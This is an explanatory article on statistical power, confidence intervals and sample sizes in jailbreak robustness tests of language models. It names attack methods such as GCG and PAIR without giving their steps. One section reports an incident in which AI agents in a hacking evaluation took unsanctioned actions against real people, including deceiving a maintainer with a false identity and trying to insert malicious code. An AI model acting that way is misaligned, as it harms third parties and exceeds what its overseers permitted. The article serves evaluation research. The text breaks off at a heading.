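# Statistical power when a safety evaluation tests fewer models or prompts

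## What does a full safety test cross, and what gets cut?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on making a weapon or for help with stalking someone. Users have found many ways around these refusals, including presenting the request as fiction, encoding it, translating it into a language in which the model had little safety training, or having a second program search for wording that works. An adversarial robustness test measures how often such methods succeed. The tester collects a set of harmful requests, applies the methods to them, sends the resulting prompts to one or more models, and counts the responses that contain what the model should have withheld.

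Nobody can try every harmful request with every method of disguising it, so a tester tries a sample of a few hundred and infers the results for the rest, much as a pollster asks a thousand voters. But a safety test can be cut in more ways than a poll. The tester can drop requests, models, methods or repeated tries, and these cuts weaken the results in different ways.

### The parts of a test

In statistics, a factor is anything an experimenter varies, and a full safety test has five. The model is the system under test. A prompt is one harmful request in its plain form, and an attack is a method that rewrites the prompt, surrounds it with other text or follows it up to get the model to comply. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a success for the attacker. Repeats are separate attempts with the same model, attack and prompt, which are needed because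 a language model's output is normally partly random, so it may refuse on one attempt and comply on the next.

The judge is the easiest of the five to overlook. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) had two judges score the same responses from seven small open models. One judge was a rule that counted a response as a successful attack if it had at least 50 characters and contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals. The other was a language model that read the content and counted full or partial help as a success. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate was 40.8% under the rule and 18.4% under the language model. Part of the gap arose because the rule recognised only straight apostrophes, and at least 49 of Llama's refusals contained curly ones.

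A cell is one combination of model and attack, run on a set of prompts. In the same study, role-play attacks on the model Mistral-7B form a cell of 50 prompts. The content judge recorded success on 31 of them, so the cell's attack success rate (ASR) is 31/50, or 62%.

The ASR has one meaning when each prompt gets a single attempt, as here, but two when each gets several. Suppose a tester makes five attempts on each of 20 prompts, and 30 of the 100 attempts succeed, spread over 12 prompts. The ASR is 30% if it measures the share of attempts that succeed, and 60% if it measures the share of prompts with at least one success. Readers need to know which of these a paper reports before they can use the number.

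A fully crossed design tests every model with every attack on every prompt. Two models, three attacks and ten prompts require 60 runs with one attempt per combination, or 120 with two. A reduced design includes only some of these runs.

How far might the 62% be from the rate that the tester would find with an endless supply of similar prompts? The standard error answers this. It is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one when the prompts are a random draw, and for a rate *p* measured on *n* independent prompts the usual formula is

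$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With *p* = 0.62 and *n* = 50, this gives a standard error of 0.069, or 6.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors (1.96) to either side of the observed rate, here from about 49% to 75%. The 95% means that if the tester repeatedly drew fresh prompts and built an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would cover the true rate. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many prompts.

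Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size, if that difference exists. Suppose an attack's true success rate is 30% against one model and 40% against another. A tester tries 100 prompts on the first model and 100 different prompts on the second, and reports a difference only if chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. The tester will detect the difference in about 32% of such tests and report "no significant difference" in the other 68%, even though the models differ.

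### Four ways to spend a tenth of the money

Suppose a tester wants to compare six models under eight attacks, using 200 prompts, five repeats of each prompt, and one judge. There are 6 × 8 = 48 pairs of model and attack, so the full test takes 48 × 200 × 5 = 48,000 runs. The budget covers only 4,800, and there are at least four ways to cut the other 90%.

| Plan | Models and attacks | Cells run | Prompts per cell | Attempts per prompt | Runs |
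|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 6 models, 8 attacks | 48 | 200 | 5 | 48,000 |
| A | 6 models, 8 attacks | 48 | 100 | 1 | 4,800 |
| B | 6 models, 8 attacks | 48 | 20 | 5 | 4,800 |
| C | 3 models, 4 attacks | 12 | 80 | 5 | 4,800 |
| D | 6 models, 8 attacks, half of the pairs | 24 | 200 | 1 | 4,800 |

Plan A keeps every cell and half of the prompts, but does not measure how a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Plan B measures that variation well, but on only 20 prompts, and the repeats will not reveal whether those prompts happen to be easy. Plan C covers a quarter of the cells fairly well and provides no data on three of the models and four of the attacks. Plan D keeps all the prompts and provides at least some data on every model and attack, but it leaves half of the model-attack pairs untested, and its value depends heavily on which half.

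Each of the four plans produces a table of success rates from 4,800 runs, so a summary that gave only the number of runs would make the plans look equally thorough.

### Why testers cut

Evaluators cut safety tests down mainly because attacks take a lot of computation. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, calculate how much two common attacks need for a single prompt. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the request. With its default settings, it needs 256,000 forward passes (trips through the network) and 500 backward passes, which compute the direction in which to change the string. PAIR uses a second language model to write and rewrite the request. It needs up to 60 responses from the target, 60 from the attacking model and 60 verdicts from the judge. At 500 tokens (word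 fragments) per response and one forward pass per token, the target and attacking model together need up to 60,000 forward passes, not counting the judging.

A plain request with a response of the same length takes 500 forward passes. By this rough count, a prompt takes 120 times as many forward passes under PAIR as it does without an attack, and about 512 times as many under GCG. In the example above, GCG is one of eight attacks, and one round of it on 200 prompts against six models would take about 307 million forward passes.

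The four plans in the example use equal compute only if every run takes the same amount. GCG uses nearly all of its compute to search for an attack string, and four more attempts with the same string require only four more responses. Plans B and C each need 960 searches (cells times prompts), while plans A and D each need 4,800. If most of a tester's attacks are of this kind, B and C will take much less compute than the number of runs suggests, and the tester could use the saving to test more prompts. For hand-written templates, where a run is little more than one response, the number of runs is a fair guide to the compute needed.

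Researchers also cut prompts for reasons other than money. Beyer and colleagues mention some who keep only the harder prompts or throw out badly written ones. Other cuts are unplanned. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports a jailbreak test of six models on 73 prompts each, which excluded other models because long jailbreak prompts made them time out or stop responding. One of the six, gemma3:1b, still timed out on 20 prompts. Beyer and colleagues had similar trouble in a much larger cross of 10 attacks, 25 models and 300 prompts. They judged every intermediate candidate that the attacks produced, 5,269,564 responses in all, but could not complete every run, partly because of technical faults and partly for lack of time. Missing runs like these also reduce the design, and a model that times out on the longest prompts is in effect tested on a different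 set of prompts from the other models.

### How small the tests are

The number of available prompts limits the size of a safety test before budget does. Beyer and colleagues say that commonly used public sets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts. AdvBench has 520, HarmBench 400, StrongREJECT 313 and JBB-Behaviors 100. Larger sets have other problems. Many of HarmfulQA's 1,920 prompts repeat one sentence pattern with a different school subject filled in, and CoCoNot's 3,528 prompts include some that not every developer would want a model to refuse.

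Researchers often test only part of a prompt set. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations in 2024 and 2025 papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, in many cases with little or no explanation of how researchers chose them.

Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small test sets have advantages. They let a university group with few processors test an idea in days, and a large effect shows up even in a small sample. For example, Andriushchenko and colleagues used 50 prompts to show that attacks tailored to each model reach very high success rates. This seems right when the question is only whether a model can be broken, since if nearly all of 50 prompts succeed, nobody needs to test another 500. But Beyer and colleagues argue that small sets save the field as a whole less work than they appear to. The next group that wants a fair comparison has to rerun every earlier method on its own selection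 of prompts, which shifts the work to later groups and may increase it. They propose that each new dataset include a small fixed subset for quick experiments, with the full set remaining the standard for main claims, though they see a risk that reviewers will come to accept the subset as good enough.

The few 2026 papers reviewed here are not a complete survey, but they fall in the same range. Niloy and Rahaman ran 50 prompts per cell with one attempt each, and tested their defences on 20 prompts and two models. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used 50 prompts from AdvBench, and *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) also used a curated subset of AdvBench for its main experiments.

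Even MLCommons, a consortium with many members that runs shared benchmarks for industry and universities, uses a much smaller set of prompts when it tests attacks. Its ordinary safety test, in which nobody attacks the model, offers more than 24,000 prompts per language. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) used 264 prompts, 24 for each of eleven kinds of hazard, on eight models. It reported results for eleven of the twelve attacks implemented, because a fault in the evaluator spoiled the results of one. If every reported attack was applied once to every prompt on every model, the test produced 23,232 attacked responses. That is a substantial test overall, but it has only 24 prompts to measure how one model handles one attack on one kind of hazard.

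### What a cut puts in doubt

The most obvious doubt is about precision, and how much it matters depends on the size of the effect. In Niloy and Rahaman's defence experiments on Mistral-7B, a system prompt reminding the model to refuse harmful requests reduced successful attacks from 10 in 20 to 2. That drop is hard to attribute to chance, although the counts rely on the faulty rule for judging success. Having the model paraphrase each request before answering raised the number from 10 to 12. Niloy and Rahaman rightly call this two-prompt difference too small to support a strong claim, though it looks larger when expressed as a rise from 50% to 60%.

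Cuts can also limit which results are comparable. If two models are tested on different sets of 50 selected prompts, their rates may differ because of the models or because of the prompts, and a larger sample on either side does not rule out the second explanation. The same problem can arise within a single test. In plan D, if one model happens to be tested with the four strongest attacks and another with the four weakest, their average attack success rates provide little evidence about which model is safer, however many prompts are used in each cell.

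The last doubt is how far the result generalises. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, distinguishes between two quantities, or estimands, that a score can estimate. The first is performance on a benchmark's fixed questions, and the second is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second are less certain because the choice of questions adds error, so two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. A developer checking whether an update broke anything on last month's 100 prompts is interested in the first, while a regulator who wants to know how the model will perform in public use is interested in the second.

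The same distinction applies to models and attacks, where samples are far smaller. Maple and colleagues found that attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses by about 21 percentage points on average in the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer, compared with 7.57 points across all eight models. They call the finding preliminary even though every model received the same 264 prompts, because testing more prompts would not have shown how a fourth small model behaves.

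## How uncertain is one model's attack success rate when there are fewer prompts?

The standard error formula comes from adding up the uncertainty of single prompts. Score a prompt 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true rate is *p*, a score of 1 turns up with probability *p* and lies 1 − *p* above the average, while a score of 0 turns up with probability 1 − *p* and lies *p* below it. The average squared distance from the average, which statisticians call the variance, is

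$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Variances of independent scores add, so the total over *n* prompts has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the total by *n* to get a rate divides the variance by *n*², giving *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The standard error is the square root of this variance.

At a true attack success rate of 10%, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points with 200 prompts and 4.2 with 50. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so the first cuts add relatively little uncertainty. Going from 200 prompts to 100 halves the number of runs and widens the confidence interval by 41%. Going to 20 makes the interval more than three times as wide as it was with 200.

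### Intervals for small samples

The textbook interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve (the normal distribution). The approximation is poor when there are few prompts and the rate is low, because the bell curve is symmetrical and counts of successes bunch up against zero. The tester also has to compute the standard error from the observed rate, so a test that happens to find too few successes produces an interval that is too narrow.

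If a model's true attack success rate is 10%, about 11% of 50-prompt tests will produce two or fewer successful attacks. The normal 95% interval then falls entirely below the true rate, since even with two successes it ends at 9.4%. Overall, the interval covers the true rate in only 88% of tests, and nearly all the misses make the model look safer than it is. With no successes, the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, so that case needs separate treatment.

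The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids most of this by computing the standard error differently. For every possible true rate, it checks whether the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that this possible rate would imply. The interval consists of all the rates that pass. With an observed rate *p̂* and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

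In the example above, this interval contains the true rate in 97% of tests. The table compares the two intervals when the observed rate is 10%.

| Prompts | Successes | Normal 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | −3.1 to 23.1% | 2.8 to 30.1% |
| 50 | 5 | 1.7 to 18.3% | 4.3 to 21.4% |
| 100 | 10 | 4.1 to 15.9% | 5.5 to 17.4% |
| 200 | 20 | 5.8 to 14.2% | 6.6 to 14.9% |

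If a tester measures a 10% attack success rate on 20 prompts, the normal interval includes impossible negative rates and has an upper limit of 23%. The Wilson interval's upper limit is 30%, so the tester cannot rule out a true success rate of almost a third.

Two other methods are common. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve and guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is. This guarantee makes the interval wider, and for 2 successes in 20 prompts it runs from 1.2% to 31.7%. A Bayesian interval starts with a prior, which states how likely each rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate was equally likely beforehand, *s* successes in *n* prompts give a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *n* − *s*) distribution, and for 2 in 20 its middle 95% runs from 3.0% to 30.4%. A reader who accepts the prior can say that the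 true rate has a 95% probability of being in this range, an interpretation that isn't valid for the other intervals.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods by simulation. They drew true rates at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 artificial tests for each rate at sizes from 3 to 100 questions, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed data, also fell short of 95%. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

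This partly contradicts *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the usual starting point for advice on the subject, which recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem. Miller assumes a large number of questions, so the two positions conflict less than the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper suggests. When the success rate is near 50%, the choice of interval hardly matters. For 75 successes in 150 prompts, Beyer and colleagues give a Clopper-Pearson interval of 41.7 to 58.3%, and the normal interval is 42.0 to 58.0%. But safety tests often involve rates near zero and cells of 20 to 50 prompts, where the normal interval is unreliable. The Wilson interval is no harder to compute. SciPy, a standard Python library, includes it, and so does the free evaluation package that Chandrahas (2026) presents in *evalci*.

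### Why repeats do not replace prompts

Everything so far assumes one attempt per prompt. Several attempts per prompt produce more data, but the extra data are worth less, because the variation in the scores has two sources. Some prompts are easier for an attacker than others, and the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Write σ_b² for the variance between prompts and σ_w² for the average variance within a prompt. With *n* prompts and *k* attempts on each,

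$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/k}{n}}.$$

More prompts shrink both terms, while more attempts shrink only the second.

Suppose that the between-prompt variance is 0.05 and the within-prompt variance 0.04. These are illustrative values, and their sum, 0.09, is the variance of a single score when the overall rate is 10%. In the budget example, plan A spent 100 attempts per cell on 100 prompts and plan B spent them on 20 prompts with five attempts each. Then

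$$SE_A = \sqrt{\frac{0.05+0.04}{100}} = 0.030, \qquad SE_B = \sqrt{\frac{0.05+0.04/5}{20}} = 0.054.$$

For the same number of attempts, plan B has a standard error of 5.4 points, compared with 3.0 for plan A. Repeating plan B's 20 prompts indefinitely would only lower its standard error to 5.0 points. To match plan A with five attempts per prompt, the tester would need about 65 prompts, or 325 attempts.

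If the tester cares only about the prompts in the test, the between-prompt term drops out, and both plans have a standard error of 2.0 points.

Miller works through a case with more randomness within prompts, in which the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. The between-prompt variance is then 1/12 and the within-prompt variance 1/6. Making six attempts per prompt instead of one reduces the variance of the overall score by 5/9, and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than 2/3. Using six times as many prompts, with one attempt each, would reduce it by 5/6 for the same total number of attempts.

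Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Miller advises against setting it to zero to remove the randomness, unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting. In an idealised version of his example, a question with a success chance above one half always succeeds at temperature zero, and a question with a chance below one half always fails. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance triples to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single random attempt before the change. The tester therefore gains no precision and can no longer improve it with repeats. The success rate itself may also shift, because a prompt on which a model complies in 30% of attempts at its normal setting may look safe at temperature zero.

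Repeats help much more when a tester compares two models on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) studied such pairs and found that the noise from random answers was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, it was about twice as large. Subtracting one model's score from the other largely cancels the difficulty of questions that are hard for both, which doesn't happen when a tester estimates the success rate of one model alone.

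### What a single attempt misses

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much a model's answers change between attempts in an actual safety test. It gave four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, without any attack applied. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, and a judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen then measured how often fewer runs would give the same majority label as all 20.

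| Runs per prompt | Agreement with the 20-run majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 95.1% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 97.8% |

By this standard, a single run therefore gave the wrong label for about one prompt in 13. Part of the disagreement came from mixing temperatures. When Larsen held the temperature fixed and compared single runs with the majority label of five runs, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Some labels also changed because the judge was inconsistent.

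The errors behind the 7.5% of wrong labels partly cancel in a single-attempt ASR, so the ASR need not be wrong by 7.5 points. On some prompts the one attempt succeeds where most would fail, and on others it fails where most would succeed. If the ASR means the share of attempts that succeed, one attempt per prompt gives an unbiased estimate, and plan A's standard error already includes the randomness. Larsen's finding matters more to a tester who wants a verdict on each prompt, for example to identify which requests need more safety training.

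The number of attempts per prompt matters most if the ASR means the share of prompts with at least one success. A prompt that succeeds on 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20, but a single attempt will usually miss it. The majority label misses it too, since a model that refuses 18 times out of 20 is counted as refusing. Larsen found 454 prompt-model pairs with at least one full compliance in the 20 runs. For half of them, an attacker could expect to need no more than two tries.

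The instability was also concentrated in certain prompts. On 68% of the prompts, Llama gave the same kind of response all 20 times, so a single run would have given the same result. But on 89% of the 112 requests involving copyrighted material, the most common kind of response appeared in fewer than 16 of the 20 runs. A tester who can only do a few runs could try every prompt two or three times, then do more runs only on the prompts where the answers differ.

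### Prompts that come in groups

The results of five attempts on one prompt are more alike than those of attempts on five different prompts. The same is true of ten rewordings of one request, or one request translated into ten languages. Statisticians call such a group a cluster and measure the resemblance within it with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the total variance that is between clusters. If ρ is 0, members of a cluster are no more alike than members of different clusters, and if ρ is 1, they all give the same result, so one member is as informative as the whole cluster.

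For clusters of equal size *m*, clustering multiplies the variance of the overall rate by the design effect,

$$\text{deff} = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

and dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In plan B, each prompt is a cluster of *m* = 5 attempts, and ρ = 0.05/0.09 = 0.56. The design effect is 3.2, so the 100 attempts carry as much information as about 31 independent ones. At a 10% rate, 31 independent attempts have a standard error of 5.4 points, the same as the earlier formula gave.

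When the clusters differ in size, or ρ is unknown, Miller recommends clustered standard errors. Within each cluster, the tester adds up how far the scores lie above the overall average, counting those below it as negative. If D_c is the total for cluster *c* and there are *n* scores in all, then

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}.$$

When scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the ordinary one, which means the test has only about 11% as many effective questions as actual ones. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics questions translated into many languages, the ratio was 1.88. A safety test that translates each prompt into several languages is clustered in the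 same way.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect by drawing many samples of 100 problems from a large pool of school mathematics problems built from templates. The standard deviation of a model's score across samples was 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. Intervals that ignored the templates were about as wide in both cases, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. With ρ at about 0.74, the design effect is 7.7, so 100 problems from 10 templates are worth about 13 independent ones.

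Qiu found much weaker clustering among coding tasks from the same software project, with ρ around 0.04. Forty tasks drawn from two projects still gave only about as much information as 26 drawn at random, because each project contributed 20 tasks and the effect of even a small ρ grows with cluster size. A tester can't infer ρ for rewordings of a harmful request from either result, and it could be anywhere between these values.

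Clustered standard errors are reliable only with enough clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, these standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow when data were scarce, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters achieved the right coverage at every sample size. Qiu instead resampled whole templates, and the resulting intervals covered the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates. When all 40 coding tasks came from one project, intervals from the same method never covered the true score, because one project provides no information on how projects differ. Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from earlier results and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, which brought coverage of single-attempt scores back to between 93% and 98%. Using this method on a small safety test requires the results for every prompt in earlier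 tests and a record of which prompts share a source.

Similar prompts do not always widen the interval. In another experiment, Qiu grouped mathematics problems by subject and difficulty. The groups added a lot of variance when each sample drew a different selection of groups, but not when every sample had the same mix. The MLCommons jailbreak test also fixes its mix of hazards. Prompts about the same hazard may well behave alike, but this need not make the overall rate for that mix less certain. The rate would be less certain if several prompts were adapted from one original request.

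### Nineteen actions in ten runs

Clustering can also distort the count itself, as a recent incident shows. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring the hacking skills of AI agents on simulated computer networks, with open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. The 19 actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs involving seven models.

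The run is a better unit than the action, because an agent that has invented one false identity to deceive a software maintainer is likely to take further steps in the same scheme. AISI writes that the 19 cases clustered into a few connected behaviours. Ten of the 122 runs went wrong, which is 8.2%, with a Wilson interval of 4.5 to 14.4%. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 runs gives 0.16 actions per run, which a reader could mistake for a 16% chance that a run goes wrong.

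Even that rate combines runs from different models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35 runs, both in a single run. The other nine affected runs must therefore have been Mythos 5's. Mythos 5's rate was 9 in 43, or 21% (interval 11 to 35%), and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 1 in 35, or 3% (interval 0.5 to 15%). If AISI had given Mythos 5 a larger share of the 122 runs, the overall rate would probably have been higher without any change in the models.

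These intervals are still too narrow, because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In a number of runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, which could have made their outcomes more alike. AISI does not give enough detail to estimate ρ. If the dependence doubled the variance, the 43 runs of Mythos 5 would be equivalent to about 21 independent ones, and its interval would widen to roughly 9 to 42%.

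The other five models had no recorded unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs, which is weak evidence that they would not behave this way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. They found that the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other providers showed similar results.

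## How many prompts does it take to tell two models apart?

When a tester compares two models, both measured rates contain error, so the gap between them is less certain than either rate alone. If each model gets its own *n* prompts, the variances add, and the standard error of the gap is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

A test at the usual 5% level reports a difference when the observed gap is larger than 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed gap would pass the threshold only half the time, and the power would be 50%. For 80% power, the true gap has to be a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because a normally distributed measurement has an 80% chance of falling no more than that far below the true value. Setting the true gap equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

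$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Suppose attacks succeed on 20% of prompts against one model and 10% against another. The bracket is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, the squared gap is 0.01, and the squared sum of the two unrounded constants is 7.85, so the tester needs 197 prompts per model. The table gives the power of other sample sizes and the lowest rate above 10% that each can distinguish from 10% with 80% power.

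| Prompts per model | Power for 20% against 10% | Lowest rate distinguishable from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29% | 32% |
| 100 | 52% | 25% |
| 200 | 81% | 20% |
| 400 | 98% | 17% |

The minimum detectable difference is 22 percentage points with 50 prompts per model and 7 points with 400. With 50 prompts, the number used in several recent papers, a tester will miss a doubling of the attack success rate 71% of the time and will tend to overestimate the increase when they do detect it. These figures use a normal approximation. Fisher's exact test is safer when successes are few, but it needs about 10% more prompts in this example.

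### When successful attacks are rare

Detecting a halving takes far more prompts when both rates are low. For true rates of 1% and 0.5%, the bracket in the formula shrinks to 0.0149, but the squared gap shrinks to 0.000025, so the tester needs about 4,670 prompts per model. Detecting a halving from any low rate *p* takes roughly 47/*p* prompts per model, so a harm ten times rarer takes ten times as many prompts.

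*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research arm of the security company APIsec, also gives 4,670. For a one-sided test, which covers a change in one direction only and so has a lower threshold, the figure is 3,679. Kaur also simulated how often existing prompt sets would detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%. The power was 18.7% for HarmBench's 400 prompts and 22.6% for AdvBench's 520. These percentages match a one-sided test; the two-sided formula gives about 13% and 15%. Even SafetyBench, the largest of the eight sets at 2,100 questions, reached only 59.3%.

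Kaur assumed the harm rates behind these results, taking them from published estimates and applying the same ones to every set, so only the number of prompts is specific to each set. At an assumed rate of 8%, half of the eight sets had enough power to detect a halving of that rate. The results showing low power therefore apply to a model that almost never complies. We can infer little from them about tests of strong attacks, where success rates are often above 20%.

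### Testing both models on the same prompts

So far each model has had its own prompts. If both models get the same ones, the tester can compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose the results for the two models above split like this:

| | Second model complies | Second model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First model complies | 8% | 12% |
| First model refuses | 2% | 78% |

The attack success rates are still 20% and 10%. The models do the same thing on 86% of the prompts, so those prompts don't show which model is safer. The evidence comes from the other 14%, the discordant prompts, which break one model but not the other.

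McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only these discordant prompts. If the models were equally vulnerable, each discordant prompt would be as likely to break the first as the second, like a coin toss. In a test of 100 prompts that matched the table exactly, the discordant prompts would split 12 to 2. Fourteen fair tosses split at least that unevenly only 1.3% of the time. This 1.3% is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference between the models. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as significant.

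If *d* is the share of discordant prompts and δ the gap between the two rates, the number of shared prompts needed for 80% power is

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here *d* is 0.14 and δ is 0.10, so the test needs about 102 prompts, compared with 197 for separate samples. The total number of runs falls from 394 to 204. The exact coin-toss version of the test is stricter than this approximation. Its power is about 74% with 102 prompts, and it needs around 115 to reach 80%.

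The saving is larger when the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. The example assumes a correlation of 0.5 between their results, and at zero correlation the formula would again give 197. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the saving for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard of ability tests. Separate samples would have needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as shared ones (range 1.33 to 5.39). Even with shared questions, 11 of the 40 gaps were too small to detect reliably with the number of questions used. On a safety evaluation, the results of two models with very different safety training may be less correlated than results on ability tests, so a tester shouldn't count on halving the number of prompts without some earlier results.

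The number of discordant prompts matters more than the total number of prompts. With five or fewer discordant prompts, the exact test cannot reach significance, because even a five-to-nil split has a p-value of 6%. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, compares refusals on 50 pairs of prompts. Its power calculation shows that detecting a three-to-one split takes about 30 discordant pairs, which is 60% of the 50. If only 30% are discordant, there are 15 such pairs, and the split must be about 84% to 16% for 80% power.

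Kaur's calculation assumes separate samples, though in practice a tester would run all of AdvBench on both models. Pairing the results could reduce the number of prompts needed, but only to a limited extent for rare harms. Pairing helps most if every prompt that breaks the safer model also breaks the other. Even then, with rates of 1% and 0.5%, only one prompt in 200 breaks just the less safe model, and the tester needs roughly 1,600 prompts to tell the two apart. AdvBench's 520 would include two or three such prompts on average.

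*SafeStart* (2026) uses this method to test whether some models' refusals weaken when fewer of their internal components are switched on for each word, so that they need less computation. It gives the same 472 requests to the original and modified versions, counts how many responses turn from safe to harmful and how many turn from harmful to safe, and applies the exact McNemar test to the two counts. The researchers also reran the original models with the prompts in a different order. The success rate moved by as much as 2.75 points, even though the models always chose their most likely next word, because graphics processors do not reproduce batched calculations exactly. McNemar's test allows for such random changes if they are equally likely in both directions, but a reader who saw only the two overall rates could mistake them for an effect of the modification.

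### When the prompts only partly match

A tester who gives each model a different selection of prompts to save money loses some or all of the benefit of pairing. With the rates in the example and 100 prompts per model, the power is 79% if both models get the same prompts. If each model gets a random half of a 200-prompt set, the halves share about 50 prompts, and an analysis that uses this overlap has a power of 63%. If the selections share no prompts, the power is 52%.

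Failed runs have a similar effect. In one jailbreak test, gemma3:1b timed out on 20 of 73 prompts, which left at most 53 for a paired comparison with another model.

Later researchers can pair a new model with an old one only if someone has published the old model's result on each prompt. If two papers use the same 100 prompts but report only overall rates, readers can make only an unpaired comparison.

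### What repeats add

Repeated attempts are more useful in a paired comparison than for a single model's success rate, because pairing and repeats remove different kinds of noise. Write σ_D² for the variance, across prompts, of the gap between the two models' chances of success, and σ_A² and σ_B² for the variance of each model's results within a prompt. With *k* attempts per model on each prompt,

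$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_D^2 + (\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/k}{n}}.$$

Pairing shrinks the first term, and repeats shrink the second.

Wang gives an example with models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. With one attempt per problem and no pairing, the gap between two models has to reach about 12 points to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many attempts alone lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

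Suppose, for illustration, that a safety tester has 100 prompts, a within-prompt variance of 0.04 for each model, and a σ_D² of 0.01. One attempt per prompt gives a standard error of 3.0 points and a minimum detectable difference of 8.4 points. Five attempts per prompt reduce these to 1.6 and 4.5 points, but about 350 prompts with one attempt each would achieve the same with 350 attempts per model instead of 500. New prompts are therefore the better use of attempts if the tester can get them. Repeats make sense when the prompt set is fixed at 100, or when extra attempts take little compute, as with GCG.

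Wang's measurements come from tests of ability. The benefit of repeating questions varied with temperature, because repeats do little when a model's answers barely change. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, randomness in the answers added more noise than the choice of questions at a temperature of 0.8, but less at 0.2.

### Ten attempts at one simulated network

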